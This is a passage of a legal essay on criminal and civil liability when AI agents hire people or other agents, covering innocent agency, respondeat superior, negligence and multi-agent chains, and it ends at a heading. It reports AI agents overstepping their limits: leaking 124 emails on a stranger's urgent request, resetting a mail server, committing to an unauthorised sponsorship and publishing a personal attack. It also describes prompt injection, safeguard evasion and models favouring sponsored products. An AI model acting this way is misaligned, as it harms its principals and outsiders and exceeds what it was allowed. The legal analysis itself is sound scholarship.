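The most awkward modern authority is a rape case from 1975. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife. Leak knew she did not consent, but Cogan said he believed she did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper about AI agents that hire people to carry out crimes, relies on this case to show that a mistaken belief can protect the person hired. Krook writes that Cogan was not charged and that the court found Leak guilty as the principal, the legal term for the person who commits the crime.

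The trial court convicted Cogan because his belief in consent was unreasonable, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*. The House of Lords then ruled in a different case, *Morgan*, that a genuine belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal cleared Cogan. Leak had been convicted of aiding and abetting, and his conviction stood. According to the passage reproduced in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, Leak had persuaded Cogan "to use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act".

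The court added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal. Alldridge objects that such a charge would have had to allege that Leak himself had sex with his wife without her consent. The act charged as rape was Cogan's, and under English law at the time, a husband who had sex with his wife without her consent did not commit rape. Alldridge prefers the explanation that a rape took place, that Cogan had a personal excuse, and that Leak was an accessory.

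Krook's broader point holds despite the mistake, because Leak was guilty although Cogan was not. But the mistake obscures that there are two ways to convict the person behind the helper. A court can treat that person as having committed the crime through an innocent agent, or as an accessory to a wrongful act that someone else did with an excuse. The accessory route can still work when the innocent-agent route fails.

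### The modern statutes

Several legal codes include versions of the doctrine. They differ on whether the intermediary must be a person, which matters when some links in the chain of delegation are software. The Rome Statute, in the last row below, is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

| Provision | Key words | Needs a person in the middle? | Mental state of the person behind |
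| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Code, title 18, section 2(b) | "willfully causes an act to be done" | No | Wilfulness, plus whatever the offence requires |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" | Yes | Whatever the offence requires |
| German Criminal Code, section 25 | commits the offence "through another" | Yes, on the usual reading | Intent |
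| Rome Statute, article 25(3)(a) | "through another person" | Yes | Intent and knowledge, unless the rules for a particular crime differ |

The US federal provision is the easiest to apply to AI agents. It covers a defendant who wilfully causes an act that would have been a federal crime if the defendant "or another" had done it directly, regardless of how many programs or people stood in between.

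Under the Model Penal Code, the person behind an unwitting helper needs only the level of fault that the offence requires. Recklessness is enough for manslaughter, for example, so someone who recklessly caused an unwitting tasker to do something fatal could be guilty of it. The 1972 English definition, by contrast, refers only to causing the act intentionally. The Code's broader rule makes no difference in the folder case, because theft requires purpose.

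The German and Rome provisions also go further than the common law. Under both, a person can commit a crime through someone who is fully responsible too, for instance by controlling an organisation whose members carry out orders. A commander can therefore be a perpetrator even if the soldiers knew what they were doing. German lawyers call the person in control the *Hintermann*, the man behind.

### Offences done in person, and helpers who find out

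Some offences can be committed only by a particular kind of person, or only with one's own body. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave a driver negligent directions. The driver followed them with proper care, and the prosecution charged the conductor with aiding and abetting careless driving. The court acquitted the conductor because the driver had not been careless and the conductor had not been driving. Alldridge thinks that the result was correct and that Parliament could create a new offence if careless non-drivers became a serious problem.

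The same difficulty would arise if an AI agent tricked a company director or a public official into doing something that is a crime only for people in that position. The words "or another" in the US statute resolve this, because it is enough that the act would have been an offence if the official had done it knowingly. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) proposed an innocent agency statute for England and Wales that would also have removed the restriction. The government accepted the proposals but will not implement them, according to the Law Commission's *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime* page. This problem doesn't arise with theft and fraud, which an AI agent is probably more likely to divide up and delegate.

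A helper may also start out ignorant and then learn the truth. Whether the helper is an innocent agent depends on what they know at the time of the act, so a courier who learns of the theft the next day was still an innocent agent. If the courier knows before picking up the folder, the courier is a thief and the person who ordered the theft becomes an accessory. This changes little for that person, because English law allows the same punishment for an accessory as for the principal.

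The change can matter more if the helper goes to the police. In *Johnson* (1841), a man suggested to a servant that they rob the servant's employer. The servant told the police and, at their request, opened the doors for him. The judge ruled the man not guilty of burglary because the servant had lawfully let him in. In *Pinkstone*, Justices McHugh and Gummow likewise held that the disguised officer's handover did not count as Pinkstone's act. They upheld his conviction for supplying the drug only because the statute defined "supply" to include sending, which he had already done with the airline's unwitting help. Kirby dissented and would have convicted him only of an attempt. A shop owner whose courier delivered the folder on police instructions might have a similar argument.

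A helper who suspects a crime but does not know of it is harder to classify. Krook cites the English rule that an accessory must know the "essential matters" of the offence, and suggests that a tasker with a policy of asking no questions might meet this requirement through wilful blindness. A courier with a passing doubt would remain an innocent agent. The person who ordered the crime is guilty either way, so the question matters mainly to the tasker.

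### Whether the AI is an innocent agent or a tool

Justices McHugh and Gummow of the High Court of Australia preferred the term "innocent instrument" to "innocent agent". They wrote that the word "agent" in this context "serves no purpose other than to confuse", since the helper need not be anybody's legal agent. Their objection also seems to count against assuming, from the shared word alone, that an AI agent is an innocent agent.

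Several scholars cited in Coco (2026), *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, would treat an AI system used to commit war crimes or other atrocities as an innocent agent, or something equivalent, so that its user commits the crime "through another person". The Rome Statute seems to support this view, because it applies whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. Coco disagrees because an AI system is not a person: "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." On Coco's view, the user is a direct perpetrator, as if they had pulled a trigger. Coco adds that the choice has little practical effect, since the user is a perpetrator in either case.

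One of Coco's examples shows why it helps to distinguish the people from the software. A specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilians. Coco treats the specialist as a direct perpetrator using a tool. That describes the software well enough, but the officers who deployed it are people who didn't know it was corrupted, and they look like innocent agents in the ordinary sense.

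Krook, by contrast, argues that AI agents have moved from being tools to being actors, because they plan, communicate and choose their own methods. That is a fair description of what they do, but it doesn't follow that the doctrine of innocent agency requires them to be agents. The law developed the doctrine for human helpers because a helper's free and informed choice could break the chain of causation, and a court had to explain why a particular helper had made no such choice. The law doesn't treat software as making choices of that kind, so a court has nothing to explain. Similarly, someone who sets a dog on a neighbour commits the assault, even though the dog decides where to bite.

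The tool view is simpler and identifies the same offender. On this view, the courier is the only innocent agent in the folder case, and the software is the means the owner used to reach the courier, much as a forged letter might have been. An AI agent's freedom to choose its methods still matters, because the result may be something its user never intended. But that is a question about the user's state of mind, and calling the software an agent does not settle it.

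### Krook's scenarios

Krook analyses five scenarios, mostly under English law. They fall into three groups: an AI agent that exceeds a lawful instruction, a user who has criminal intent or cannot be identified, and many users or AI agents acting together. The table lists Krook's verdicts but omits the AI agent, which Krook never finds liable.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Tasker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
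| AI agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User with criminal intent | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful blindness |
| Unidentified user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful blindness |
| Team of AI agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

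In the first scenario, a user types "make me lots of money" and the AI agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers through the online marketplace Fiverr to register a company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked. Krook finds that possibly nobody is guilty, because the user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the freelancers may not have known of one. That seems right for the period before the user returns. A user who then understands the scheme and keeps it running for the money has formed the missing intent, and any freelancer who still does not know about the crime becomes that user's innocent agent.

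Guilt is much easier to assign in the second scenario, in which a user gets round the AI agent's safety restrictions and has it plan a bank robbery. The agent hires people to rent a van, drive it, and teach the user to shoot and pick locks. The user is guilty, which Krook explains by calling the user a perpetrator, an accessory or a conspirator. The first label is enough if the user robs the bank in person. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so it does not cover a user whose only helpers are software and unwitting taskers.

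Two of Krook's other statements about this scenario need correcting. Citing *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), Krook writes that a user who orders one crime is also liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent. Krook also writes that helpers are generally immune if the robbery never happens, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 created offences of assisting and encouraging that apply whether or not the crime occurs, as vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* notes. A tasker who knowingly trained a robber could therefore be guilty even if the robber never attempted the robbery.

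Krook's table lists an unidentified user, who hides behind a false connection or a shell company, as not liable. This confuses guilt with proof, because an offender is guilty even if nobody catches them. Krook makes a better point that the taskers may be the only people the police can find, which gives the police a strong incentive to blame them for the crime.

In the last scenario, a user instructs several AI agents, which instruct other agents, which then hire taskers. Krook compares this to terrorist cells, where each branch knows only its own part. A user who set it up to commit a crime is liable. Otherwise, Krook expects that there will often be nobody to convict, and that developers can point to the huge number of ways AI agents from different companies might interact.

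The length of the chain matters less here than Krook implies. In an 1803 English case, conspirators had cheated the Crown with false payment vouchers, which passed through the post and the hands of innocent people before reaching the officials who paid. The court treated the delivery as the conspirators' own act. The same principle would apply to a chain of ten subagents, provided that the person at the top intended the crime, although a long chain makes that intention harder to prove.

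In Krook's count, only 1 of 20 results is a clear case of liability, while 10 depend on knowledge, intent or negligence and 9 involve no liability. The 20 results come from assessing 4 parties in each of 5 scenarios, and 5 of the 9 "not liable" results belong to the AI agent, which no court could convict. An ordinary burglary with one burglar and three innocent bystanders would produce 1 liable result out of 4. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often a crime would go unpunished, though the first scenario does show a real gap. Krook proposes new offences and duties to fill it.

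### The doctrine applied to the folder

The owner who ordered the theft is guilty of it. The owner intended the taking, and the only person who carried it out believed that the folder belonged to the client. It doesn't matter that a program wrote the words "left behind", or that the owner never knew a courier was involved. Under *Michael*, an offender is still guilty when the helper was unexpected, and no other person made a free and informed choice between the instruction and the taking.

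That could change if someone at the company running the subagent read the posting, realised whose folder it was and let the job go ahead in order to get the folder. That employee would be using the courier as an innocent agent, and the owner would probably be an accessory. If the receptionist told the courier that the folder belonged to the rival and the courier took it anyway, the courier would be the thief.

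The owner who did not care how anyone got the prices is harder to convict. Recklessness is not enough for theft, so a prosecutor would have to show that the owner intended a theft, or was wilfully blind in a court that treats wilful blindness as equivalent to intent. This gives owners who understand the doctrine a reason to avoid putting an instruction to steal in writing.

The owner who wanted only lawful research is not guilty, and neither is the courier. If nobody at the other company knew about the folder, no one is an offender under the doctrine. The rival has still lost the folder, but any remedy would have to come from civil law.

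## The view that whoever deploys an AI agent answers for what it does

The rival can claim compensation without finding an offender. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the cyclist can claim from the driver's employer, even if the employer chose a good driver, trained them well and maintained the van. This is called vicarious liability, and *respondeat superior* is its most familiar form. Some lawyers would apply the same rule, or something close to it, to AI agents. The shop owner chose to use software to find out the rival's prices and stood to gain from it, so on this view the owner should also bear the losses it causes.

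### The case for liability without fault

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" employee, one who is not worth suing because they have no money. Human employees are liable for their own torts, but few could pay for a serious injury, which is one reason the law lets victims claim from the employer. An AI agent can never pay, so Lior concludes that the person or company in control of it should, even if they were not careless. Scholars have also compared AI systems to products, animals, slaves and a new class of "electronic persons". Lior argues that these comparisons come down to the same arrangement, in which a human is responsible for something that cannot pay.

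The principal gains from the AI agent's work, decides what work it does and can insure against accidents. The victim often can't prevent the harm. In the folder case, the rival did not know that anyone's software was looking for its prices.

Lior's economic argument depends on the difference between how carefully someone does something and how often they do it. Suppose a firm runs an AI agent 10,000 times a month and, despite reasonable care, one run in 10,000 does $5,000 of damage to an outsider. Under negligence law the firm pays nothing, so it has no reason to ask whether all those runs are worth having. Under strict liability it pays about 50 cents a run, and will drop any run worth less than that. This argument has grown stronger since 2020, because having an AI agent repeat a task thousands of times now costs very little.

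The insurance argument is weaker. Lior writes that when an AI agent cannot itself be liable, its principal is "primarily" rather than vicariously liable, and that a principal can insure against vicarious liability for an agent's acts but not against primary liability. If that were generally true, the people Lior wants to hold liable could not insure against that liability. The claim is probably too broad, since ordinary liability policies cover the holder's own negligence, but a deployer would take a risk by assuming that an existing policy covers an AI agent.

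### Employment, a wrong and the scope of the job

*Respondeat superior* requires an employee, a tort by that employee, and a close enough connection between the tort and the job. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) treats a legal agent as an employee if the principal decides how the work is done or has the right to decide, even if the principal never checks on the work. Unpaid helpers can also be employees. The *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) referred instead to control of the worker's "physical conduct", a test that would fit software poorly.

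The employer's liability depends on the employee's. If the driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into the van, the driver committed no tort, so the employer is not liable. In *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), one of the cases Lior cites, a court in Washington, D.C. described the employer's liability as "limited to that of the servant".

An employee acts within the scope of the job when doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. Under the Restatement, conduct falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts call a small deviation a detour and a large one a frolic, after an English judge's remark in *Joel v Morison* (1834) about a servant "going on a frolic of his own". The employer is liable for a detour but not for a frolic. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework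 for AI Agents* gives the example of someone hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket, and hits a car during the stop. Most courts would probably call that a detour.

Some courts decide whether an employer is liable by looking at the employer's business instead of the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk from shore leave and opened the valves of the drydock that held his ship, damaging both. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because sailors returning drunk to their ship are a characteristic risk of running one.

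The choice between these tests matters a lot for AI agents. Lior argues that an AI agent can never leave the scope of its job, because it has a single purpose and no interests of its own. That was easier to believe in 2020 than it is now, when an AI agent may handle email, payments and hiring for the same principal. An attacker can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that sends its deployer's customer files to a thief is not serving the deployer's purpose in any ordinary sense. The *Bushey* test handles this case better, because hijacking is a characteristic risk of letting software act on text from strangers.

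### Independent contractors

Someone who hires a plumber is generally not liable if the plumber carelessly floods the flat below. The plumber is an independent contractor, who agrees to produce a result and decides how to achieve it. Contractors usually run their own businesses and can carry their own insurance, so the law normally leaves the victim to claim from them.

Under this exception, a deployer whose AI agent hires a freelancer for every risky step could get the benefit of the work while the freelancer, earning $35, carries the liability. Whether these workers are really contractors is disputed, but marketplaces usually describe them that way. The deployer need not plan to shift liability this way, because an AI agent with access to a hiring marketplace may find freelancers the easiest people to use.

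The law already limits the exception. Anyone who carelessly selects, trains, keeps on or supervises a helper is liable for that carelessness, whether the helper is an employee or a contractor. Open Casebook illustrates the Restatement's version of this rule, section 7.05, with a pizza shop that knowingly hires a driver who likes to drive blindfolded. Likewise, a company that lets its AI agent hire strangers without any checks may be negligent in selecting them.

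Some duties also remain with the person who owes them, even if someone else does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. The driver had been careful and the mechanic was a contractor, but the court held the driver liable because she could not delegate the duty to keep her brakes in order. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), where a pupil suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The court held that the school's duty of care still covered the lesson.

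This rule is promising for AI agents because liability depends more on whether the duty was performed properly than on who did the work. A hospital that owes a patient a careful reading of a scan should owe it whether the reader is an employee, a contractor or a program. But courts recognise only a limited set of such duties, and many depend on an existing relationship, which the shop owner and the rival do not have. The nearest rule for them, in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, makes someone liable for a contractor's trespass on land if they had reason to know that the work was likely to involve one. If a court extended that rule to taking a folder, an owner who did not care how anyone got the prices might be liable.

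### When a legal agent hires someone else

The law has long had rules for helpers who hire helpers. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a subagent in the older legal sense is a legal agent of both the person who appointed them and that person's principal. If the shop owner had hired a human investigator who properly appointed a courier as this kind of subagent, the courier would have been acting for the owner too.

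The investigator would have needed authority to make the appointment. Kolt explains that agents usually lack this authority, with two main exceptions. The first applies when the investigator reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal agrees. The second applies in an emergency, when the investigator cannot reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. The emergency exception would not cover an AI agent that has to get prices by Friday.

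If a program takes the investigator's place, no legal agent has appointed the courier. One solution is to treat the company behind the program as the legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a customer who uses an AI agent to make transactions could be the principal, with the company that provides it as the legal agent. In the folder case, the company running the subagent would then be responsible to the owner for the courier. The owner may still object that it never agreed to any hiring. Clicking "accept" on terms that mention third-party services is weak evidence of agreement to send a stranger into a competitor's office.

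### Whether the employer's rule fits software

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by another person, and a program is not a person in law. If an AI agent sends a false message by itself, no employee has committed a tort for which the employer could be liable. Lior would therefore hold the principal primarily liable. That may be good policy, but it is a new rule of strict liability under an existing name. Lior partly accepts this, arguing that strict liability is right for AI even if readers reject the comparison with employees.

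A court could avoid the problem by asking whether the AI agent's conduct would have been a tort if an employee had done it. This is difficult when a rule depends on intention, as Ayres and Balkin discuss in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, but carelessness is easier to judge from outward conduct. The approach seems fair to victims, who should not lose a claim because the company replaced an employee with software.

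A simpler approach is to treat the AI agent as the deployer's instrument. The deployer then sent the false message, just as a person who posts a letter has sent it. This works well for statements and contracts, but most torts also require the deployer to have been at fault. A careful driver whose car fails without warning, for example, is often not liable for the crash. *Maloney* was different because a mechanic had been negligent.

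### Ordinary negligence

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks tort law needs adjusting more than replacing. A deployer can be negligent in choosing an AI agent that is unsuitable for the job, in supervising it too little or in relying on it too heavily. AI agents are unpredictable, but Herbosch argues that this is rarely a defence, because a deployer only has to foresee the general kind of harm to be liable. Doctors also cannot predict which patients will react badly to a drug, but the law still expects them to take care.

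The amount of supervision required depends on its cost. Herbosch uses a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), known as the Learned Hand test after the judge who wrote it. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose reviewing each person an AI agent wants to hire costs $5 of staff time. If one unreviewed hire in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 loss that a review would have prevented, the expected loss is $20 a hire, and skipping the review is negligent. If only one in 10,000 does, the expected loss is $2, and the company may skip the review. Hardly anyone has figures this precise, so a court would have to estimate them with the help of experts.

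Herbosch expects more of a deployer who knows more. A specialist who uses a simple, well-documented tool should face something close to strict liability, while the buyer of a self-driving car cannot be expected to understand all the ways it might fail. Herbosch also warns that constant approval requests make people less attentive. A company that has its staff approve 500 hires a day could technically satisfy the formula without anyone reading the postings.

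Lior and Herbosch mainly disagree about accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Lior would make the principal pay for them. Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for most harm but thinks strict liability is too inflexible for deployers. Herbosch also worries that people who must pay for all the harm a technology causes, but get only part of its benefits, will provide too little of it. That worry is reasonable for medical research, which may help future patients, but much weaker for a shop owner looking up a rival's prices, since the owner gets most of the benefit.

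Herbosch's argument about foresight also relies on AI systems being limited to specific tasks whose risks are easy to identify. Herbosch accepts that this could change as the systems become more autonomous. An AI agent that can hire people, spend money and write to strangers can go wrong in many more ways than a system that reads scans, so its deployer could more plausibly say that a particular kind of harm never occurred to them.

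### Objections from agency law

The employer's rule assumes it is reasonably clear who the employer is. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are "shadow principals", who keep a strong and mostly hidden influence over an AI agent while it is supposedly acting for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the same phrase and include platforms and advertisers. A human employee may also have loyalties outside work, but a developer can change an agent's behavior overnight with an update, which is more control than an employee's old school has.

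Lee wants to adapt agency law to this problem, which Lior had partly anticipated. Lior discusses a company that used an algorithm with discriminatory results. Lior would treat the company as the sole principal if it chose what the algorithm should optimise, but sees a better case for sharing responsibility if the designer built those choices in. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply when the developer shaped the AI agent's general behaviour and the deployer supplied one sentence of instructions.

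Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that AI agents cannot carry out a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also cite a study in which one AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner called the request urgent, and another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. They argue that *respondeat superior* "does not fit" because courts developed its scope-of-employment test for workers who get drunk, get tired or have personal motives.

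These failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer, but they do little to protect a deployer from outsiders' claims, because the duties that Cheong and colleagues examine are owed to the principal. An employer whose driver is disloyal, forgetful and bad at following instructions still has to compensate the cyclist. If anything, evidence that AI agents are unreliable makes it harder for a deployer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Cheong and colleagues think the intuition behind the doctrine "remains sound" and that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

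Kolt examines what a principal can do to manage an AI agent. Employers influence people with pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, none of which affects an AI agent unless someone has programmed it to respond to them. Programming it to seek money for itself could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which bonuses would not fix. Monitoring is expensive at the speed AI agents work, and other AI agents used as monitors would have the same weaknesses.

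So a deployer has fewer ways to improve an AI agent's conduct than an employer has to improve its staff's. The deployer can still restrict what the agent may do, pay for more checking or use the agent less. Strict liability gives it a reason to do all three, which supports Lior's view. But the developer may be the only one who can correct the underlying behaviour, and making the deployer pay affects the developer only if the deployer can recover the money from the developer or switch to another one.

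Kolt also cites a warning that the control test, which makes principals liable only for helpers they control, could let people who use AI agents avoid liability by controlling them less. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it.

### Tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) tries to keep the old doctrines by choosing among them based on how a person and an AI agent worked together. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes acting together as having plans that fit together. Yao claims only that a record of AI agents' work can show where it departed from the person's plan, not that the agents have intentions.

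In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and the usual rules on defective products apply. In joint planning, the person may set a goal and leave the AI agent to work out how to reach it, which Yao compares to hiring a contractor. The AI agent may also give advice that the person carries out, which Yao compares to a professional relying on a consultant. In autonomous drift, the AI agent replaces the person's goal with another. Yao compares this to a frolic and would free the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

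Yao tells courts to classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by asking four questions of the log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the AI agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as affecting outsiders or being irreversible, without confirmation?

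One of Yao's examples, from a *New York Times* report, is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classes this as joint planning, because the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, and would place responsibility first with whoever built or supplied an AI agent that could make such a commitment without asking. Whether Heyneman owed the money is a separate question, which under the Restatement's rule on apparent authority would depend on whether the organisers reasonably believed, because of something he had done, that the AI agent could agree to the sponsorship.

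The comparison with contractors favors users. A client can usually leave the victim to sue the contractor, but an AI agent can't be sued, so Yao would have the victim sue the developer or supplier instead. Users may therefore be better off giving vague instructions than careful ones, which is the incentive Kolt warns about. Yao reduces this problem by assigning part of the fault to users who knowingly grant very broad powers.

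The distinction between an unauthorised means and a new goal may also be too fine to determine liability. In another of Yao's examples, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an AI agent's code contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer. Its operator had told it to contribute code and to blog. The attack could have been a way of getting the code accepted or a goal in itself, and under Yao's test the subgoals recorded in the log determine which it was. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what produced its answer. The division of liability between operator and developer should therefore not depend on the recorded subgoals alone.

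### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on attribution is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. It attributed the statement to the airline and then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. This is close to Herbosch's approach and is not strict liability. The decision does not bind other courts.

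In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination case continue against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The judge accepted, at that stage, that Workday could be the employers' legal agent under discrimination law because they had handed part of their hiring to it. This resembles the Stanford suggestion, since the legal agent was the company, not its program.

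In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts made by trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That test made sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input, but it would be much less useful for an AI agent that wrote its own job posting.

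Two other cases concern the responsibility of an AI system's users and its developer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge allowed product liability claims to proceed against the developer of a chatbot app after the death of a teenager who had used it. The developer also ran the app, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between it and a separate deployer.

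These cases suggest that a company will struggle to blame its own software, though none of them involved an AI agent that hired a person or passed work to another company's AI agent. California's AB 316 now bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy alone as a defence.

### The employer's rule and the folder

In the folder case, the courier has probably committed a tort. Taking someone else's property can be conversion even when the taker honestly believes they are entitled to it, so the courier may be liable in tort while being innocent of theft. An employer could be vicariously liable for that tort. But a courier who accepts one job through a marketplace looks more like a contractor than an employee, and the company running the subagent looks like the shop owner's contractor. Because vicarious liability doesn't ordinarily cover contractors, liability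 might not pass from the courier to the company or from the company to the shop owner.

Suppose the company's subagent had been a human employee, told to find the rival's prices and given access to a hiring marketplace. Hiring the courier would then have been within the scope of the job, because fetching the folder served the assigned task, even though the method was wrong. At worst it would have been a detour. It would have been closer to a frolic if an attacker's planted message had caused the subagent to collect a folder unrelated to prices.

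An owner who ordered the theft is liable for their own intentional wrong, without any special rule. If the owner wanted only lawful research, liability depends on the approach.

| Approach | What the rival must show | Who probably pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing *respondeat superior* | A tort by an employee within the scope of the job | Nobody above the courier, if the courier is a contractor |
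| Lior | The AI agent caused the loss while working for a principal | The owner, the company running the subagent, or both |
| Herbosch | Careless choice or supervision by a deployer, or a defect for which the developer is liable | Most likely the company running the subagent |
| Yao | An unauthorised means, used without confirmation | The company or a developer, probably not the owner |

The company running the subagent is the most natural target for a claim. It let software hire strangers and could have required someone to read the postings. The rival might still recover very little in negligence, because the folder itself is worth almost nothing and the main loss is commercial. Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits claims for purely economic loss.

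The owner could become liable after the fact. Kolt notes that under the Restatement, a principal is liable for a legal agent's tort if the principal ratifies it, or approves it afterwards. If the final report mentioned the folder and the owner still used it to set next season's prices, the rival could argue that the owner had approved the taking. If the report contained only a list of prices, the owner would have had nothing to approve.

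## The view that chains of agents need new liability rules

A claim against the company running the subagent helps the rival only if the rival can find that company and the company can pay. The shop owner may not be able to name the company either, because the owner's AI agent could have picked it from an agent card seconds before sending the task. Some lawyers think cases like this need new rules, since courts made the existing rules for businesses that mostly know whom they are dealing with.

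### When no person chose the combination

Srinivasan argued in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that chains of agents need new liability rules. Most current proposals assume that one company builds an AI system, another deploys it and a user directs it. But company X's agent might pass a task to company Y's, which then calls company Z's. X and the user didn't select Z and may not know that it exists. Srinivasan calls the delegation "an emergent runtime decision", meaning that the software made it while running and no human chose that particular set of agents.

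Harm may also come from the combination of agents rather than from any one of them. For example, X's agent might shorten a client's request and drop the word "draft", Y's agent might treat the contract as final, and Z's agent might sign and send it. Y's and Z's agents would both have acted sensibly on the text they had, and even X's omission would have been harmless if a person had checked the contract before it went out.

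X allowed combinations of this kind, even though nobody chose this particular one. It could have limited its agent to a list of companies it had checked. A firm that lets a purchasing clerk buy from anyone is in a similar position, and few people would say it has no responsibility for the suppliers. Anyone arguing for new rules therefore has to show that existing law cannot hold X, Y and Z liable, and Srinivasan tries to show this for three doctrines.

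### Whether existing law already has an answer

Under the component parts doctrine in American product liability law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product unless the maker played a substantial part in fitting the component into it. The assembler is responsible for the whole product. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes the parts are fixed and known in advance. A court would have to decide whether X is the assembler of a product whose parts it never specified.

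A court could deal with much of this by treating the way X's agent selects other agents as part of X's design. A car maker whose machine bought brakes from whichever supplier answered first could hardly defend itself by saying that it had not picked the supplier. The harder problem is that Y runs its agent on its own computers and sends X only the results, which looks more like a service than a component. That problem already exists for a single AI agent, but chains make it more common.

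Srinivasan also argues that *respondeat superior* requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when agents delegate across companies. But the law does not require specific authorisation. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway, and the court held that the company could be liable because he was doing his job, however badly. The rule fails here, as in the folder case, because an AI agent is not an employee and the company it calls usually looks like a contractor.

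The third doctrine is joint liability, under which several wrongdoers can be liable for the same harm. The victim usually has to show that each defendant contributed to it. Srinivasan thinks this is nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one of them could show that he had not caused the injury. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened.

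These cases help less than they seem to, because both hunters had been careless and were in court, and the patient knew which hospital he had been in. Someone harmed by a chain of AI agents may not know how many companies were involved, let alone which of them was careless. Srinivasan's argument is strongest here, and it is mainly about proof. Two of the three measures in the post, mandatory handoff logs and verifiable identities for AI agents, address that problem, and the third is a rule for dividing liability.

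### California and the European Union

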